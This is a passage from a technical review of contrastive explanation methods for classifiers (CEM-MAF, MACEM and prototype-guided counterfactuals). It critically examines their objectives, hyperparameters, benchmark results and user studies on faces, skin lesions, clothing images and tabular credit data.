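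Some useless explanations would also score 100%, because the score doesn't measure whether a PP is small or whether a PN makes sense to a person. A method that returned the whole image as the PP would get full marks, since the complete input always keeps its own label. An adversarial example with invisible changes would pass as a counterfactual. The paper doesn't report average PP sizes.

The share of searches that find anything would have been more informative, but Dhurandhar and colleagues don't report how many inputs they tried or how many searches failed.

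They didn't measure stability either. Two nearly identical invoices could get different PNs, and so could the same invoice under different values of β or κ. A reviewer asked them to discuss how sensitive the results are to the weights in the objective, but the published paper only compares results on digits with and without the autoencoder.

Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, observe that researchers judge most attribution methods by looking at the results, which invites confirmation bias. One remedy they describe is to randomise the network's weights and check whether the explanations change. This would have been a useful control for the digits, because the autoencoder could make a stroke look convincing whatever the classifier had learned.

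No one tested whether the explanations helped people predict what a network would do, either. The experts judged reasons for a label they already knew. A harder test would show people some explanations and then ask them to predict the network's labels for new inputs. A study with 200 users came only later, with CEM-MAF.

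## CEM-MAF and the addition of concepts to colour images (2019 to 2021)

CEM's add-only constraint requires every feature to have a base value that represents absence, but no colour in a photograph has that meaning. CEM-MAF therefore adds concepts such as makeup or high cheekbones instead of brightness.

Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) give the fullest account of CEM-MAF in *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations*. They first posted the paper in 2019, and its title still included "monotonic attribute functions" in February 2020. By 2021 they had changed the title, several settings and the main table of results.

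### Why a brighter pixel is not an addition

A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. CEM's rule could apply to all three, so that each may rise but never fall. However, as Luss and colleagues note, an object darker than its background becomes invisible when its pixel values rise towards the background value. A dark mole on pale skin would fade in this way, and the rule would count its disappearance as an addition. The rule would also forbid adding sunglasses to a pale face, because that makes pixels darker.

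The red, green and blue values also have to be consistent with each other. Raising only the red values in one patch of a face tints the patch, and few people would call the tint a facial feature. Even in a greyscale image, the search may return a realistic picture in which the added part has no clear meaning. CEM's autoencoder term can't prevent this, because it only measures whether the whole image looks realistic.

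Luss and colleagues therefore define addition through attribute functions gᵢ, each of which increases as a named concept becomes more present. For faces, each function is a small classifier. One, for example, returns a value near 1 if the person is wearing lipstick and near 0 if not. Adding to an image means raising at least one of these values without lowering any of the others. If one of the functions detects sunglasses, putting them on the person counts as an addition, however the pixel values change.

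The list of concepts now determines what counts as an addition. Luss and colleagues list bangs but not a visible forehead, so covering the forehead with hair is an addition and uncovering it is a removal. If they had listed a visible forehead instead of bangs, uncovering it would be the addition and covering it the removal. The classifier being explained does not determine which choice is right.

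### The objective for a pertinent negative

The search runs inside a generative model. Write D for the generator, z for a latent code and x = D(z) for the image that the generator makes from it. The original image x0 has the code z0. CEM-MAF finds a PN by solving

minimise over z: c · max(margin(x), −κ) + γ · Σᵢ max(gᵢ(x0) − gᵢ(x), 0) + β · Σᵢ |gᵢ(x)| + η · ‖x − x0‖₂² + ν · ‖z − z0‖₂²

The first term is the loss from CEM, which is lowest once another class leads t0 by κ.

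The second term replaces the add-only constraint. It adds up how far each attribute has fallen below its original value, and is zero if none has fallen.

The third term adds up the values of all the attributes in the new image. Luss and colleagues include it to keep the number of additions small, so that the explanation contains one or two concepts instead of six.

The last two terms measure the distance between the images and the distance between their latent codes. The two distances can rank images differently. A tutorial notebook for AIX360, IBM's explanation toolkit, logs a search on a photograph of a man. At the first logged iteration, the squared distance was 20 between the codes and 7,022 between the images. At iteration 240, the code distance had risen to 266 and the image distance had fallen to 1,644. Measured by the codes alone, the first image would have ranked as closer to the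 original, even though its pixels differed much more.

CEM-MAF has no autoencoder term because its generator produces every candidate image. In CEM, the add-only constraint was strict, and realism was a penalty that the search could trade against other penalties. CEM-MAF instead restricts the search to images the generator can produce and makes the add-only constraint a penalty.

The method depends on the quality of the generator. If the generator cannot produce an unusual hat, the PN for a person wearing one will probably leave it out. The method also needs the code z0, which Luss and colleagues list among the inputs to their algorithm, but a GAN cannot convert an image into a code. The notebook downloads a ready-made code with the photograph, but users who want an explanation for their own picture must first find a code that reproduces it.

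Readers who move between the two methods should be careful with β and γ, which have different meanings in each.

| Weight | CEM, PN | CEM-MAF, PN | CEM-MAF, PP |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | L1 norm of the change to the features | Total of the attribute values in the new image | Number of image regions kept |
| γ | Autoencoder error | Attributes lost | Attributes gained |
| c | Classification loss | Classification loss | Classification loss |

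In CEM, γ = 100 pushes the result towards a realistic image, while in CEM-MAF it pushes the result towards a PN that removes nothing. The code is also confusing because, for a PN, the notebook sets a parameter called gamma to 1, leaves beta empty and passes the two attribute weights under other names. The toolkit's reference page, AIX360's *Local White Box Explainers*, has a heading for contrastive explainers but no entries under it.

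### The networks behind the search

CelebA contains celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as bangs or narrow eyes. Luss and colleagues trained a ResNet50 classifier to sort these faces into eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not smiling. For the generator, they used an existing progressive GAN, which is trained to generate small, coarse faces first and then faces at higher resolutions.

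They chose 11 of the 40 attributes and trained a small network for each on 10,000 images. The list leaves out smiling, age and sex, because telling someone that a face counts as smiling because it smiles would be useless. In the 2020 version, Luss and colleagues report how often each function was right on 1,000 test images:

| Attribute | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gray hair | 93.5% |
| Blonde hair | 93.1% |
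| Bangs | 93.0% |
| Wearing lipstick | 90.6% |
| Heavy makeup | 87.9% |
| Black hair | 86.5% |
| High cheekbones | 84.5% |
| Bags under eyes | 79.3% |
| Narrow eyes | 78.8% |
| Brown hair | 76.3% |
| Oval face | 63.7% |

The function for oval faces is wrong for more than one face in three, yet some of the explanations rely on it. In the 2020 examples, an added oval face helps to explain both a change from young to old and a change from not smiling to smiling. The high figures also need some caution, because gray hair is probably rare among celebrities and a function that always answered "no" might score almost as well. Luss and colleagues list robustness to errors in the attribute functions as future work.

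The skin lesion images come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and fall into seven categories, including melanoma (a skin cancer) and nevus (an ordinary mole). They have no attribute labels, so Luss and colleagues trained a DIP-VAE, a variational autoencoder whose training penalises correlations between the entries of the latent code. The penalty is meant to make each entry control one visible property (disentanglement). To find out what an entry controlled, they varied it from −3 to 3 with the others fixed and looked at the resulting images. One entry made the lesion larger and another made it more oval. From the 32 entries, they picked ten that seemed relevant to the categories, covering size, roundness, darkness and the sharpness of the border.

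For these images, the attribute function is the entry itself, with its sign reversed if a lower value means more of the concept. The researchers named the entries based on their own interpretation of the pictures. Training can make two entries uncorrelated without making either match a word a dermatologist would use.

They used the same approach for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, with four entries for sleeve length, shoe mass, heel length and waist size. The separation is visibly incomplete, since raising one entry adds fabric to the middle of a shirt but also removes its sleeves.

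### Running the search

CEM's solver shrinks each pixel change separately and sets the small ones to exactly zero. CEM-MAF can't do this for a PN, because the L1 norm applies to the output of the attribute functions, which depend on the code through two successive networks. Luss and colleagues instead use subgradient descent, which works like gradient descent but picks one valid slope wherever the objective has a kink. No attribute stays at exactly its old value, so they suggest a threshold above which an increase counts as an addition.

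Each round takes 1,000 steps at a fixed c. The search starts with c = 1, multiplies it by 10 after a round without a PN and halves it after a success. With nine rounds, one PN takes 9,000 steps. For a face, every step needs gradients through the generator, the classifier and all 11 attribute functions. The halving rule also converges on a value of c less well than CEM's rule, because a failure after several successes multiplies c by 10 again.

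The required lead κ was 5 in the 2020 version and between 0.02 and 0.05 in 2021, probably because the scale changed. The notebook uses κ = 5 with logits, whereas Luss and colleagues describe the later values in terms of confidence, which suggests probabilities. If so, a PN of a face would only need to give the new class 41% and the old one 39%.

Among the candidates that pass the test on their scores, the search returns the one whose code is closest to z0. It does not use the attribute terms in this last choice, so it returns a candidate that adds three concepts and removes a fourth over one that adds a single concept if the former's code is slightly closer.

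The notebook shows a shorter run of one round of 250 steps at c = 10. The classifier labelled the man in the photograph as old and not smiling, and the search returned an old, smiling man with the message "Added High_Cheekbones". The new class's logit exceeded the old one's by 8.4, above the required margin of 5. The logged classification losses equal c · max(0, margin + κ), so this code adds κ to the published loss, as the CEM code does. AIX360 hosts the trained GAN, attribute functions and face classifier on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so others can repeat the example without training anything.

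### How the search can remove concepts

Luss and colleagues report a pertinent negative that violates the add-only constraint, which they explain is possible because the constraint is only a penalty in the search. A woman whom the classifier labelled young and not smiling becomes a man, and the listed changes are the addition of a single hair colour and the removal of her bangs. Her hair was black with brown highlights, so the change to a single colour also seems to be a removal.

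The printed objective permits such removals more freely than this explanation implies. The derivation that follows is not in the paper. The β term is supposed to limit additions, but it sums everything present in the new image, including concepts that were there from the start. Removing one of those makes the term smaller. Take an attribute with original value a and a new value v that is lower but not negative. Together, the two attribute terms come to

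γ · (a − v) + β · v = γ · a − (γ − β) · v

If β = γ, the part that depends on v cancels out, so the sum of the terms is the same however much of the concept is removed. Luss and colleagues report β = γ = 100 for CelebA. With these values, the terms for an attribute at 0.9 add up to 100 × 0.9 = 90 if the search leaves it unchanged. If the search reduces it to 0.2, the reduction of 0.7 contributes 70 and the remaining 0.2 contributes 20, so the sum is still 90.

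The table gives the combined cost for an attribute that started at 0.9, with γ = 100:

| New value | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 100 | β = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised to 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Kept at 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 90 | 180 |
| Cut to 0.2 | 70 | 70.2 | 90 | 110 |

At β = 100, the attribute terms penalise additions and ignore removals. Only the two proximity terms still penalise removing the bangs, and they penalise every other change to the image as well. The search is then for a counterfactual with few additions rather than for a PN. If β exceeded γ, the attribute terms would reward removals. Counting only increases in the β term, as in Σᵢ max(gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x0), 0), would avoid the problem, since the penalty would then be γ for each unit removed and β for each unit added.

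The AIX360 notebook sets both attribute weights to 100, and its log is consistent with the derivation. Subtracting the classification loss and the two distances from the logged total should leave the two attribute terms. From iteration 30 onwards, this remainder stays between 165 and 197. The log includes one attribute loss, which ranges from 36 to 104 after multiplication by 100. When this loss rises, the rest of the remainder tends to fall, as we would expect if one term measures what the search has removed and the other measures what is still present. But the log has no definition of this loss, so the agreement doesn't prove that the code follows the printed formula.

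The 2020 version adds that the experiments on faces "required experimenting with β = 0". At that setting, removals carry the full penalty of 100 per unit, but nothing limits the number of additions. For one photograph of a young, smiling man, the choice of β determined whether the explanation was about his age and sex or about his smile. When Luss and colleagues kept only the latent proximity term as a regulariser, the PN was an old, smiling woman with brown hair, makeup and bangs. When they penalised the number of attributes, it was a young man who was not smiling, with one added attribute.

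### What the pertinent negatives look like

Many of the PNs for faces are easy to understand. The search turns two young, smiling men into women by adding makeup, and in one case also black hair. Both PNs have shinier lips and smoother skin. Another young man, who is not smiling, becomes a smiling one when the search raises his cheekbones, and his mouth also stretches into a closed smile.

That last example shows a weakness in how the method names its additions. Nothing in the objective rewards raising an attribute. The search changes the image until the label flips, and the explanation then lists the attributes whose values went up. A smile lifts the cheeks, so the cheekbone function probably responds to most smiles. Smiling is not on the list of available attributes, so "high cheekbones" may be the closest term for it, and the classifier may have reacted to the mouth.

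Similarly, an explanation limited to 11 attributes can't include a change outside that list. If the classifier judged age partly by the lighting, a PN could alter the lighting, and the explanation would include only whichever listed attribute also increased. Luss and colleagues call PNs "directly actionable" because making the stated changes would alter the prediction. The search guarantees this only for the complete new image, so a different picture of the same man with higher cheekbones might keep its label. One could test the named attribute by increasing it while changing the rest of the face as little as possible, but Luss and colleagues report no such test.

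The lesion explanations agree with medical descriptions in some cases. The classification changes from melanoma to nevus when the lesion is made rounder, and melanomas tend to be asymmetrical because cancer cells grow irregularly. It changes from benign keratosis, a harmless growth, to melanoma when the centre is made darker. Luss and colleagues took their descriptions of the lesion types from the health website Healthline and report no assessment by dermatologists.

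It is also hard to say what "adding" means in these examples. Some PNs are rounder and another is more oval, and one is lighter while another is darker, so the same property changes in opposite directions. The ten latent entries cover only four properties, so two entries might capture roundness in different ways, but a reader just sees a list of changes in either direction. The weights don't explain this as they do for faces, because β was 1 for the lesions and the penalty for lowering an attribute kept almost its full strength. The more likely cause is that size and shape have no natural direction of "more", so whether smallness counts as an added concept depends on which direction is labelled positive.

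The β term also works differently here because the latent entries can be negative. If a small lesion has a size value of −2, enlarging it to the average value of 0 lowers the term. The term therefore pulls lesions towards the average rather than limiting additions.

### Pertinent positives from superpixels

For a PP, CEM-MAF hides parts of the original photograph and needs no generator. It first divides the picture into about 200 superpixels, small patches of neighbouring pixels that belong together. A mask M has one entry for each patch, and M(x0) is the picture with only the selected patches showing. The search solves

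minimise over M: c · max(−margin(M(x0)), −κ) + γ · Σᵢ max(gᵢ(M(x0)) − gᵢ(x0), 0) + β · ‖M‖₁

The first term favours keeping the original label, and the last favours using few patches. The middle term penalises any increase in an attribute's score when parts of the face are hidden. Such an increase can be accidental, for example if the hidden patches are dark and the function for black hair wrongly detects them as hair.

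A mask made only of zeros and ones has no gradient to follow, so the search works in stages:

1. It lets each entry take any value between 0 and 1 and runs 1,000 iterations of soft thresholding (100 in the 2020 version), without the momentum that CEM uses.
2. Among the masks that pass a test on the score, it takes the one with the smallest L1 norm.
3. It ranks the patches by their values in this mask and shows them one at a time, highest first, until the classifier gives the original label.

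The AIX360 notebook prints the last stage for the old man who is not smiling. With the highest-ranked patch alone, the classifier labelled the image as young, male and not smiling. Adding the second patch changed "not smiling" to "smiling", and adding the third changed it back. The label stayed the same with the fourth and fifth patches. The sixth changed it to old, male and not smiling, and the search stopped.

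Those six patches are enough for the label, but they may not be the smallest set. The sixth patch and one other might have been enough, but the search never tests that pair. The notebook's introduction makes the stronger claim that the classification would change if any one feature in the PP were missing, but the procedure establishes this only for the last patch added.

PPs also bring back the problem of choosing a base value, which attribute functions solved for PNs. Hidden patches must have some colour, and the classifier has to label an image that is mostly that colour. The network was trained on complete faces, so its predictions on six isolated patches may not show much about how it classifies photographs. In 2020, Luss and colleagues noted that the PPs for nevi contained a single superpixel, which they attributed to a heavy bias in the data towards that class. The classifier may predict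 "nevus" for almost any image. They suggest using very small PPs to find classifiers that need further checking before anyone relies on them, and this seems a better use for PPs than explaining single photographs.

### The comparison with LIME and Grad-CAM

The main results table compares pertinent positives with the regions selected by Grad-CAM and by LIME, which CEM's developers had also used for comparison. Grad-CAM uses gradients in a late layer of the network to draw a heatmap of the regions that most affect the score. Luss and colleagues (2021) used at least 100 images per dataset. For each method, they counted the superpixels it selected (single pixels for Fashion-MNIST) and checked whether these alone kept the label. They also added the selected parts one at a time and correlated the classifier's confidence with the order of addition, where −1 means that every addition raised the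 confidence.

| Dataset | Method | Parts selected | Label kept | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CEM-MAF | 11.1 | 100% | −0.57 |
| | LIME | 66.0 | 56.8% | −0.41 |
| | Grad-CAM | 32.0 | 32.6% | 0.11 |
| Skin lesions | CEM-MAF | 25.8 | 100% | −0.73 |
| | LIME | 79.3 | 98.9% | −0.61 |
| | Grad-CAM | 174 | 97.4% | −0.42 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothes | CEM-MAF | 52.1 | 100% | −0.50 |
| | LIME | 236 | 95.1% | −0.47 |
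| | Grad-CAM | 330 | 58.0% | 0.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | CEM-MAF | 38.9 | 100% | −0.41 |
| | LIME | 240 | 100% | −0.58 |
| | Grad-CAM | 210 | 78.8% | −0.27 |

CEM-MAF scores 100% because it keeps adding patches until the label matches. LIME and Grad-CAM are not designed to find a sufficient set of patches. A fairer comparison would add patches in the order each method ranks them, stop when the label matches, and count how many were needed. The small size of CEM-MAF's pertinent positives is still a meaningful result, because a search could reach the matching label and still need half the picture.

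For faces, LIME left about a third of each picture visible, yet the classifier gave the same label in only 56.8% of cases. CEM-MAF left about a twentieth visible, and the label never changed. CEM-MAF's eleven patches are unlikely to contain more evidence about a face than LIME's sixty-six, so it is more plausible that the classifier is erratic on mostly hidden faces and that a search with access to its gradients can find combinations of patches that happen to keep the label.

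CEM-MAF had a better correlation than both other methods on colour images. Luss and colleagues say it was on par with LIME on greyscale images, but LIME was ahead by 0.17 for shoes. If the stated uncertainties, 0.06 for CEM-MAF and 0.04 for LIME, are standard errors, that gap is more than twice what chance would typically produce.

The figures in the 2020 version were quite different. For faces, CEM-MAF selected 16.0 superpixels on average, LIME 75.1 and Grad-CAM 17.6, and LIME and Grad-CAM each kept the label in 30% of cases. For lesions, Grad-CAM selected 95.6 superpixels and kept the label in 50% of cases, compared with 174 superpixels and 97.4% in the 2021 version. All the percentages in the 2020 table are multiples of ten, and the paper showed ten pictures from each of the two datasets, so the averages for each dataset may come from only those ten pictures. The settings for PPs had also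 changed by 2021. The 2021 figures are better to cite. In both versions, CEM-MAF selected the fewest superpixels on faces and kept the label most often.

The table has no results for PNs, although the new definition of addition is the paper's main contribution. It would have been useful to know how many attributes a typical PN adds, how often a PN removes a concept, and how many searches fail.

### Trousers without a pertinent negative

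CEM can't handle colour images, so Luss and colleagues compared it with CEM-MAF on Fashion-MNIST. They trained one classifier for six kinds of clothes and another for three kinds of shoes, and they show six pictures.

For a pair of trousers, CEM found no PN with a reasonably small number of added pixels. CEM-MAF turned the trousers into a coat by adding sleeves and filling the space between the legs with fabric. CEM found PNs for the other five pictures, but they usually changed only a few pixels and looked almost the same as the originals. For a sneaker, the classifier labelled CEM's PN a sandal, with no visible reason for the change. CEM-MAF turned the sneaker into an ankle boot by adding a heel and more fabric.

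To a person, the boot is clearly the better explanation, but it isn't necessarily the more accurate one. If a few grey pixels change the network's classification from sneaker to sandal, then its classification of sneakers is fragile, and CEM's PN reveals this. CEM-MAF can't return such a picture, because its generator produces only images that look like clothes or shoes. The missing PN for trousers is also a single case, and CEM's result depends on its weights. Still, the example supports Luss and colleagues' view that CEM succeeded on handwritten digits partly because their structure is so simple that adding one stroke often makes a different digit.

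The pertinent positives (PPs) were less helpful on these pictures. Both methods kept scattered pixels with little recognisable shape. LIME and Grad-CAM selected far more pixels and gave nicer images, but Luss and colleagues remark that these only show the user that a T-shirt is classified as one because it looks like one.

### The user study

Luss and colleagues ran two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, to find out whether people value contrastive explanations. Each survey had 100 participants, all working in information technology. They saw faces from a set of 76 CelebA images, with a sentence such as "The system thinks the image shows a young male who is smiling."

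Each participant went through 24 trials. In each, they saw one explanation and rated its usefulness on a five-point scale, from not understanding it to completely understanding which features the system had used. Then a second explanation from a different method appeared below the first, and they rated how much it added. The first survey compared CEM-MAF, LIME and Grad-CAM, and each participant saw all six ordered pairs four times. The second survey treated the PN and the PP as separate explanations, so each participant saw all twelve ordered pairs twice.

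CEM-MAF scored higher on both questions, by a margin that Luss and colleagues call slight. They report p-values of 0.0018 for usefulness and 0.0006 for added value in the comparison with Grad-CAM. In the second survey, participants rated the PNs highest and the PPs about the same as Grad-CAM, which showed that the lead came from the PNs.

The PNs, however, came with text that named the change, such as added makeup, whereas the other explanations were pictures that participants had to interpret for themselves. We therefore can't tell from the study whether people preferred the PNs because they were contrastive or because they were in words. Luss and colleagues attribute the PNs' success partly to the text and propose generating descriptions for the visual methods too. A version of the survey with PNs as pictures only, or with captions for all the methods, would have addressed this. In the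 first survey, CEM-MAF also had the advantage of combining two explanations in one.

LIME may have been at a disadvantage as well. To make the comparison fair, Luss and colleagues limited it to the number of superpixels in the PP, which is about a fifth of what it would otherwise have shown, based on the averages in the 2020 table. They also found that participants considered visual explanations with few superpixels less useful, so the limit probably lowered LIME's ratings.

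The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the system. Luss and colleagues decided against asking participants to predict the classifier's output because they expected that task to favour methods that show more of the picture. They also rejected a decision task, because people can recognise a smile without help. Buçinca and colleagues, whom they cite on the prediction task, warn in the title of their paper that proxy tasks and subjective measures can both be misleading. An explanation that named the wrong feature in clear English might have scored well in this survey, and no deliberately wrong explanation was included to test this.

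## Contrastive explanations for tables and text (since 2019)

The black background of a handwritten digit gives CEM a natural base value, but tables rarely have one. In a table, a bank balance or age of zero is a real value, not a missing one. Text has a different problem, since a sentence has no blank features for a search to fill in. For tables, one method chooses a base value for every column, and another drops the distinction between adding and removing features, as do the methods for text.

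### Base values for a table

Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, adapted CEM to tables under the name MACEM. It works with any classifier that returns class probabilities, including decision trees and random forests (large collections of trees that vote). Each feature i has its own base value bᵢ. A PN may only move features away from their base values, and a PP may only move them closer:

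PN: |xᵢ − bᵢ| ≥ |x0ᵢ − bᵢ| for every feature i

PP: |xᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ |x0ᵢ − bᵢ| for every feature i

These rules are the same as CEM's if every base value is 0 and no feature can be negative. The paper's formula for PNs has a strict inequality, which would force every feature to change, but the paper's wording, "at least as far away", fits the version above. For a PP, the elastic net measures the distance from the base values. Both objectives can include a term that favours probable inputs, but the experiments don't use it.

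Ideally, the user sets the base values. Otherwise, MACEM uses the median for numbers and the most common value for categories. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that common values are the least interesting. For example, most people in a set of health records don't have cancer, so having it stands out. However, a common value can still be strong evidence for a classifier. A median income may be what gets an applicant a loan.

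The choice of base value can change the explanation even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose an applicant earns £20,000, incomes in the data range from 0 to £100,000, and the classifier grants loans to anyone earning at least £25,000.

| Base value | Incomes a PN may use | Smallest PN |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £20,000 or more | £25,000 |
| £22,000 | Up to £20,000, or £24,000 or more | £25,000 |
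| £30,000 | Up to £20,000, or £40,000 or more | £40,000 |
| £65,000 | Up to £20,000 | None |

With a base value of £30,000, the explanation involves doubling the applicant's income, although a 25% rise would be enough. With a base value of £65,000, it can't include a higher income.

The search may not even find the PN in the third row. The CEM code in Seldon's Alibi library follows the same rule for base values. It keeps a change only if the new value is farther from the base value than the original value is, and otherwise resets the feature. The solver would have to jump from £20,000 to the permitted incomes above £40,000 in one step.

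### The "no information" setting in Alibi

Alibi calls the base value the "no information" value and stops with an error if there isn't one. Users can set it for each feature or let the library use the median or mean of the training data. Seldon calls this automatic choice naive, stresses the need for domain knowledge, and considers the code most suitable for images and for tables without categorical features.

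Alibi's *Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) applied to MNIST* sets the value to −1 for digits whose pixels range from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white). Every pixel is above −1, so brightening a pixel always counts as adding. Any value of −0.5 or less would have the same effect, because the code uses it only to compare distances.

When Seldon's code tests a PP, it gives the classifier the original input minus the altered one, regardless of the base value. If the base value is £30,000 and the search moves an income from £50,000 to £35,000, the classifier receives £15,000, whereas MACEM would pass on £35,000. A feature that hasn't moved reaches the classifier as 0, which is mid-grey in the digit example. Users should therefore be wary of Alibi's PPs for tables unless 0 means "nothing there" in every column.

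### Categories as frequencies

Categories such as occupation have no natural order, but MACEM's solver needs numbers. If a category occurs n times and the most common one occurs m times, MACEM gives it the value

(m − n) / (m − 1)

Categories with 11, 6 and 1 occurrences get the values 0, 0.5 and 1. The search moves between these values and rounds to the nearest one before each query.

This orders the categories by frequency rather than by meaning. Two categories with the same frequency get the same number, so rounding can't distinguish them. The most common category is also the base value, so a PN can never replace a category with a more common one. For example, if most applicants have a job and a refused applicant doesn't, MACEM can't return having a job as the PN.

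Dhurandhar and colleagues also describe an alternative that treats a category as a set of probabilities, draws samples from it and averages the classifier's outputs. They consider this method better founded in theory, but it needs many more queries, so they used frequencies in their experiments.

### Estimating gradients from queries

Without access to the classifier's internals, MACEM estimates how the loss changes by testing nearby inputs. It picks q random directions uⱼ of length 1, moves the input a distance μ in each, and compares the outputs. For d features, the paper prints this estimate:

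d/(q·μ) · Σⱼ [(f(x + μuⱼ) − f(x)) / μ] · uⱼ

The formula divides by μ twice, but it should divide only once. Consider a linear function f(x) = a·x, whose gradient is a. The difference between the outputs is μ(a·u), and dividing by μ once leaves a·u. The average of (a·u)u over all directions is a/d, and multiplying by d gives a. The printed formula instead gives a/μ, which is 100 times too long at μ = 0.01. The paper's claim that the estimate is correct on average for a smoothed version of f also requires a single division, so the second μ is probably a misprint.

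With 50 directions, each step takes 51 predictions, so a search of 100 steps takes 5,100. Testing every feature in both directions would take 40 predictions per step for a table with 20 features and 9,738 for the largest table in the experiments, which has 4,869 features. Using 50 directions therefore saves predictions on large tables, but the gradient estimate is very noisy. For a linear function of d features, q directions give an expected squared error of (d − 1)/q times the squared length of the gradient. The typical error is therefore about 0.6 times the gradient's length with 20 features and about ten times with 4,869.

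The experiments used decision trees and random forests. A tree's output is constant until a feature crosses one of its thresholds, so a small μ will usually show no change. The search can make progress only if μ is large enough to cross a threshold. The paper's error bound also doesn't apply to trees, because it assumes a function with a smoothly changing gradient.

### A refused loan and five datasets

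In an example from the German Credit data, a decision tree rejects a loan application. The PP shows that the tree would still reject it if the applicant did not need a co-applicant and had less credit card debt. The PN shows that the tree would approve it if the applicant had more money in the checking account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

Two of the three changes in this PN are decreases, which CEM would forbid if the base value were 0. MACEM allows them if the lower values are farther from the median or mode, so whether "fewer dependants" counts as an addition depends on the other applicants in the data. The applicant could follow the advice about the account but could hardly reduce the number of dependants.

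A small tree also lets readers check an explanation against the rules the classifier used. For one German Credit applicant, the two most important features in the PP were the first two on the path through the tree. The last two features on the path were the most important and third most important in the PN. Dhurandhar and colleagues saw a similar pattern for over 80% of inputs in this dataset and in one on smells. This makes sense because the smallest change that alters a tree's prediction often crosses one of the last thresholds on the path. This check provides better evidence than a plausible-looking picture, but it covers only trees with at most five levels.

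The main experiments compared MACEM with LIME on five public datasets. LIME produces feature weights rather than PPs and PNs, so Dhurandhar and colleagues built substitutes. They made PPs by resetting the features that counted against the label to their base values, and PNs by resetting the features that supported it. All of MACEM's PPs kept the label and all of its PNs changed it. The table shows LIME's validity for random forests, and how well each method's ranking of features in its PPs correlated with a ranking based on resetting features to their base values.

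| Dataset | Examples | Features | LIME PPs that keep the label | LIME PNs that change it | PP ranking, MACEM | PP ranking, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 89.6% | 9.0% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| FICO (credit) | 10,459 | 24 | 46.5% | 40.8% | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Sky Survey | 10,000 | 17 | 47.3% | 39.8% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Vertebral Column | 310 | 6 | 91.0% | 19.2% | 0.20 | −0.02 |
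| Olfaction (smells) | 476 | 4,869 | 74.2% | 19.2% | 0.73 | 0.62 |

As with CEM, the search guarantees MACEM's 100%. The substitutes also put LIME at a disadvantage, because they move features towards the base values, which a PN is not allowed to do, and are built without checking the label.

The rankings are more informative. Across trees and forests, and PPs and PNs, MACEM had the higher correlation in 19 of 20 comparisons. It also scored higher in 19 of 20 on a third measure, the overlap with the features of an ideal PP or PN. But the ideal was either a suitable training example or MACEM's own answer, whichever was closer to the base values, so MACEM was partly scored against its own output.

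An expert in finance and an expert in neuroscience each judged 50 randomly chosen explanations (apparently 50 of each kind) without knowing which method had produced them. For the trees, the finance expert found 41 of MACEM's PPs and about 34 of LIME's reasonable, along with 39 of MACEM's PNs and 15 of LIME's. The neuroscientist accepted 43 of MACEM's PPs and 34 of LIME's, and 40 of MACEM's PNs and 18 of LIME's. The gap for PNs is too large to be chance, but most of LIME's substitutes didn't change the label. The result confirms that experts can recognise a poor PN, which was less clear from the invoice study of CEM.

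### Counterfactuals guided by a typical example

*Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) presents a method developed at Seldon that allows changes in either direction, so it finds counterfactuals instead of PNs and needs no base values.

They had noticed that CEM's realism term, which uses an autoencoder trained on all the data, can check whether an altered input looks realistic but not whether it looks like a member of its new class. In their example, a model predicts that a house is worth less than £500,000, and adding bedrooms alone raises the prediction above that. The altered house may be realistic, but its floor area is still typical of a cheaper house.

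To deal with this, they add a term to CEM's objective:

θ · ‖ENC(x0 + δ) − proto‖₂²

ENC is the half of the autoencoder that produces the code. For each class other than t0, the prototype is the average code of the K training examples from that class whose codes are closest to that of x0. The search then moves toward the nearest prototype. Without an encoder, it moves toward a nearby training example from another class, found with a k-d tree, a data structure for fast nearest-neighbour searches.

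Van Looveren and Klaise propose two measures of realism based on autoencoders. For a counterfactual x, AE_new is an autoencoder trained only on the new class, AE_old only on the original class, and AE_all on everything:

IM1 = ‖x − AE_new(x)‖₂² / ‖x − AE_old(x)‖₂²

IM2 = ‖AE_new(x) − AE_all(x)‖₂² / ‖x‖₁

Lower values are better for both IM1 and IM2. An IM1 below 1 means the autoencoder for the new class rebuilds the counterfactual better than the one for the old class. IM2 is low when the autoencoder for the new class and the general one produce similar images.

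On handwritten digits, they generated about 1,500 counterfactuals for each version of the objective. Every version includes the elastic net.

| Other terms in the objective | Seconds | Gradient steps | IM1 | IM2 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Label, autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Label, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Label, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
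| Prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

The prototype made the search more than four times as fast and improved both measures, but it made the changes less sparse. The elastic net and label term alone gave the smallest changes. CEM's autoencoder term barely changed IM2, which is useful evidence about CEM, although these searches had no add-only constraint.

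Even with the prototype, IM1 on digits stayed above 1 on average, meaning that counterfactuals still resembled the old digit slightly more than the new one. Results were better on a table of 30 measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours, where the prototype cut IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94 and the time from 2.68 to 0.35 seconds. This test covered 19 patients with five runs each.

IM2 also has a weakness, because its denominator depends on where zero lies on the pixel scale. With pixels between −0.5 and 0.5, black and white both add 0.5 to the norm, while mid-grey adds nothing. A greyer image therefore gets a worse score for the same difference in the numerator. Van Looveren and Klaise also ran a statistical test against real digits. For new classes with more than 200 examples, it mostly rejected the versions without a prototype. They didn't ask people to judge the images.

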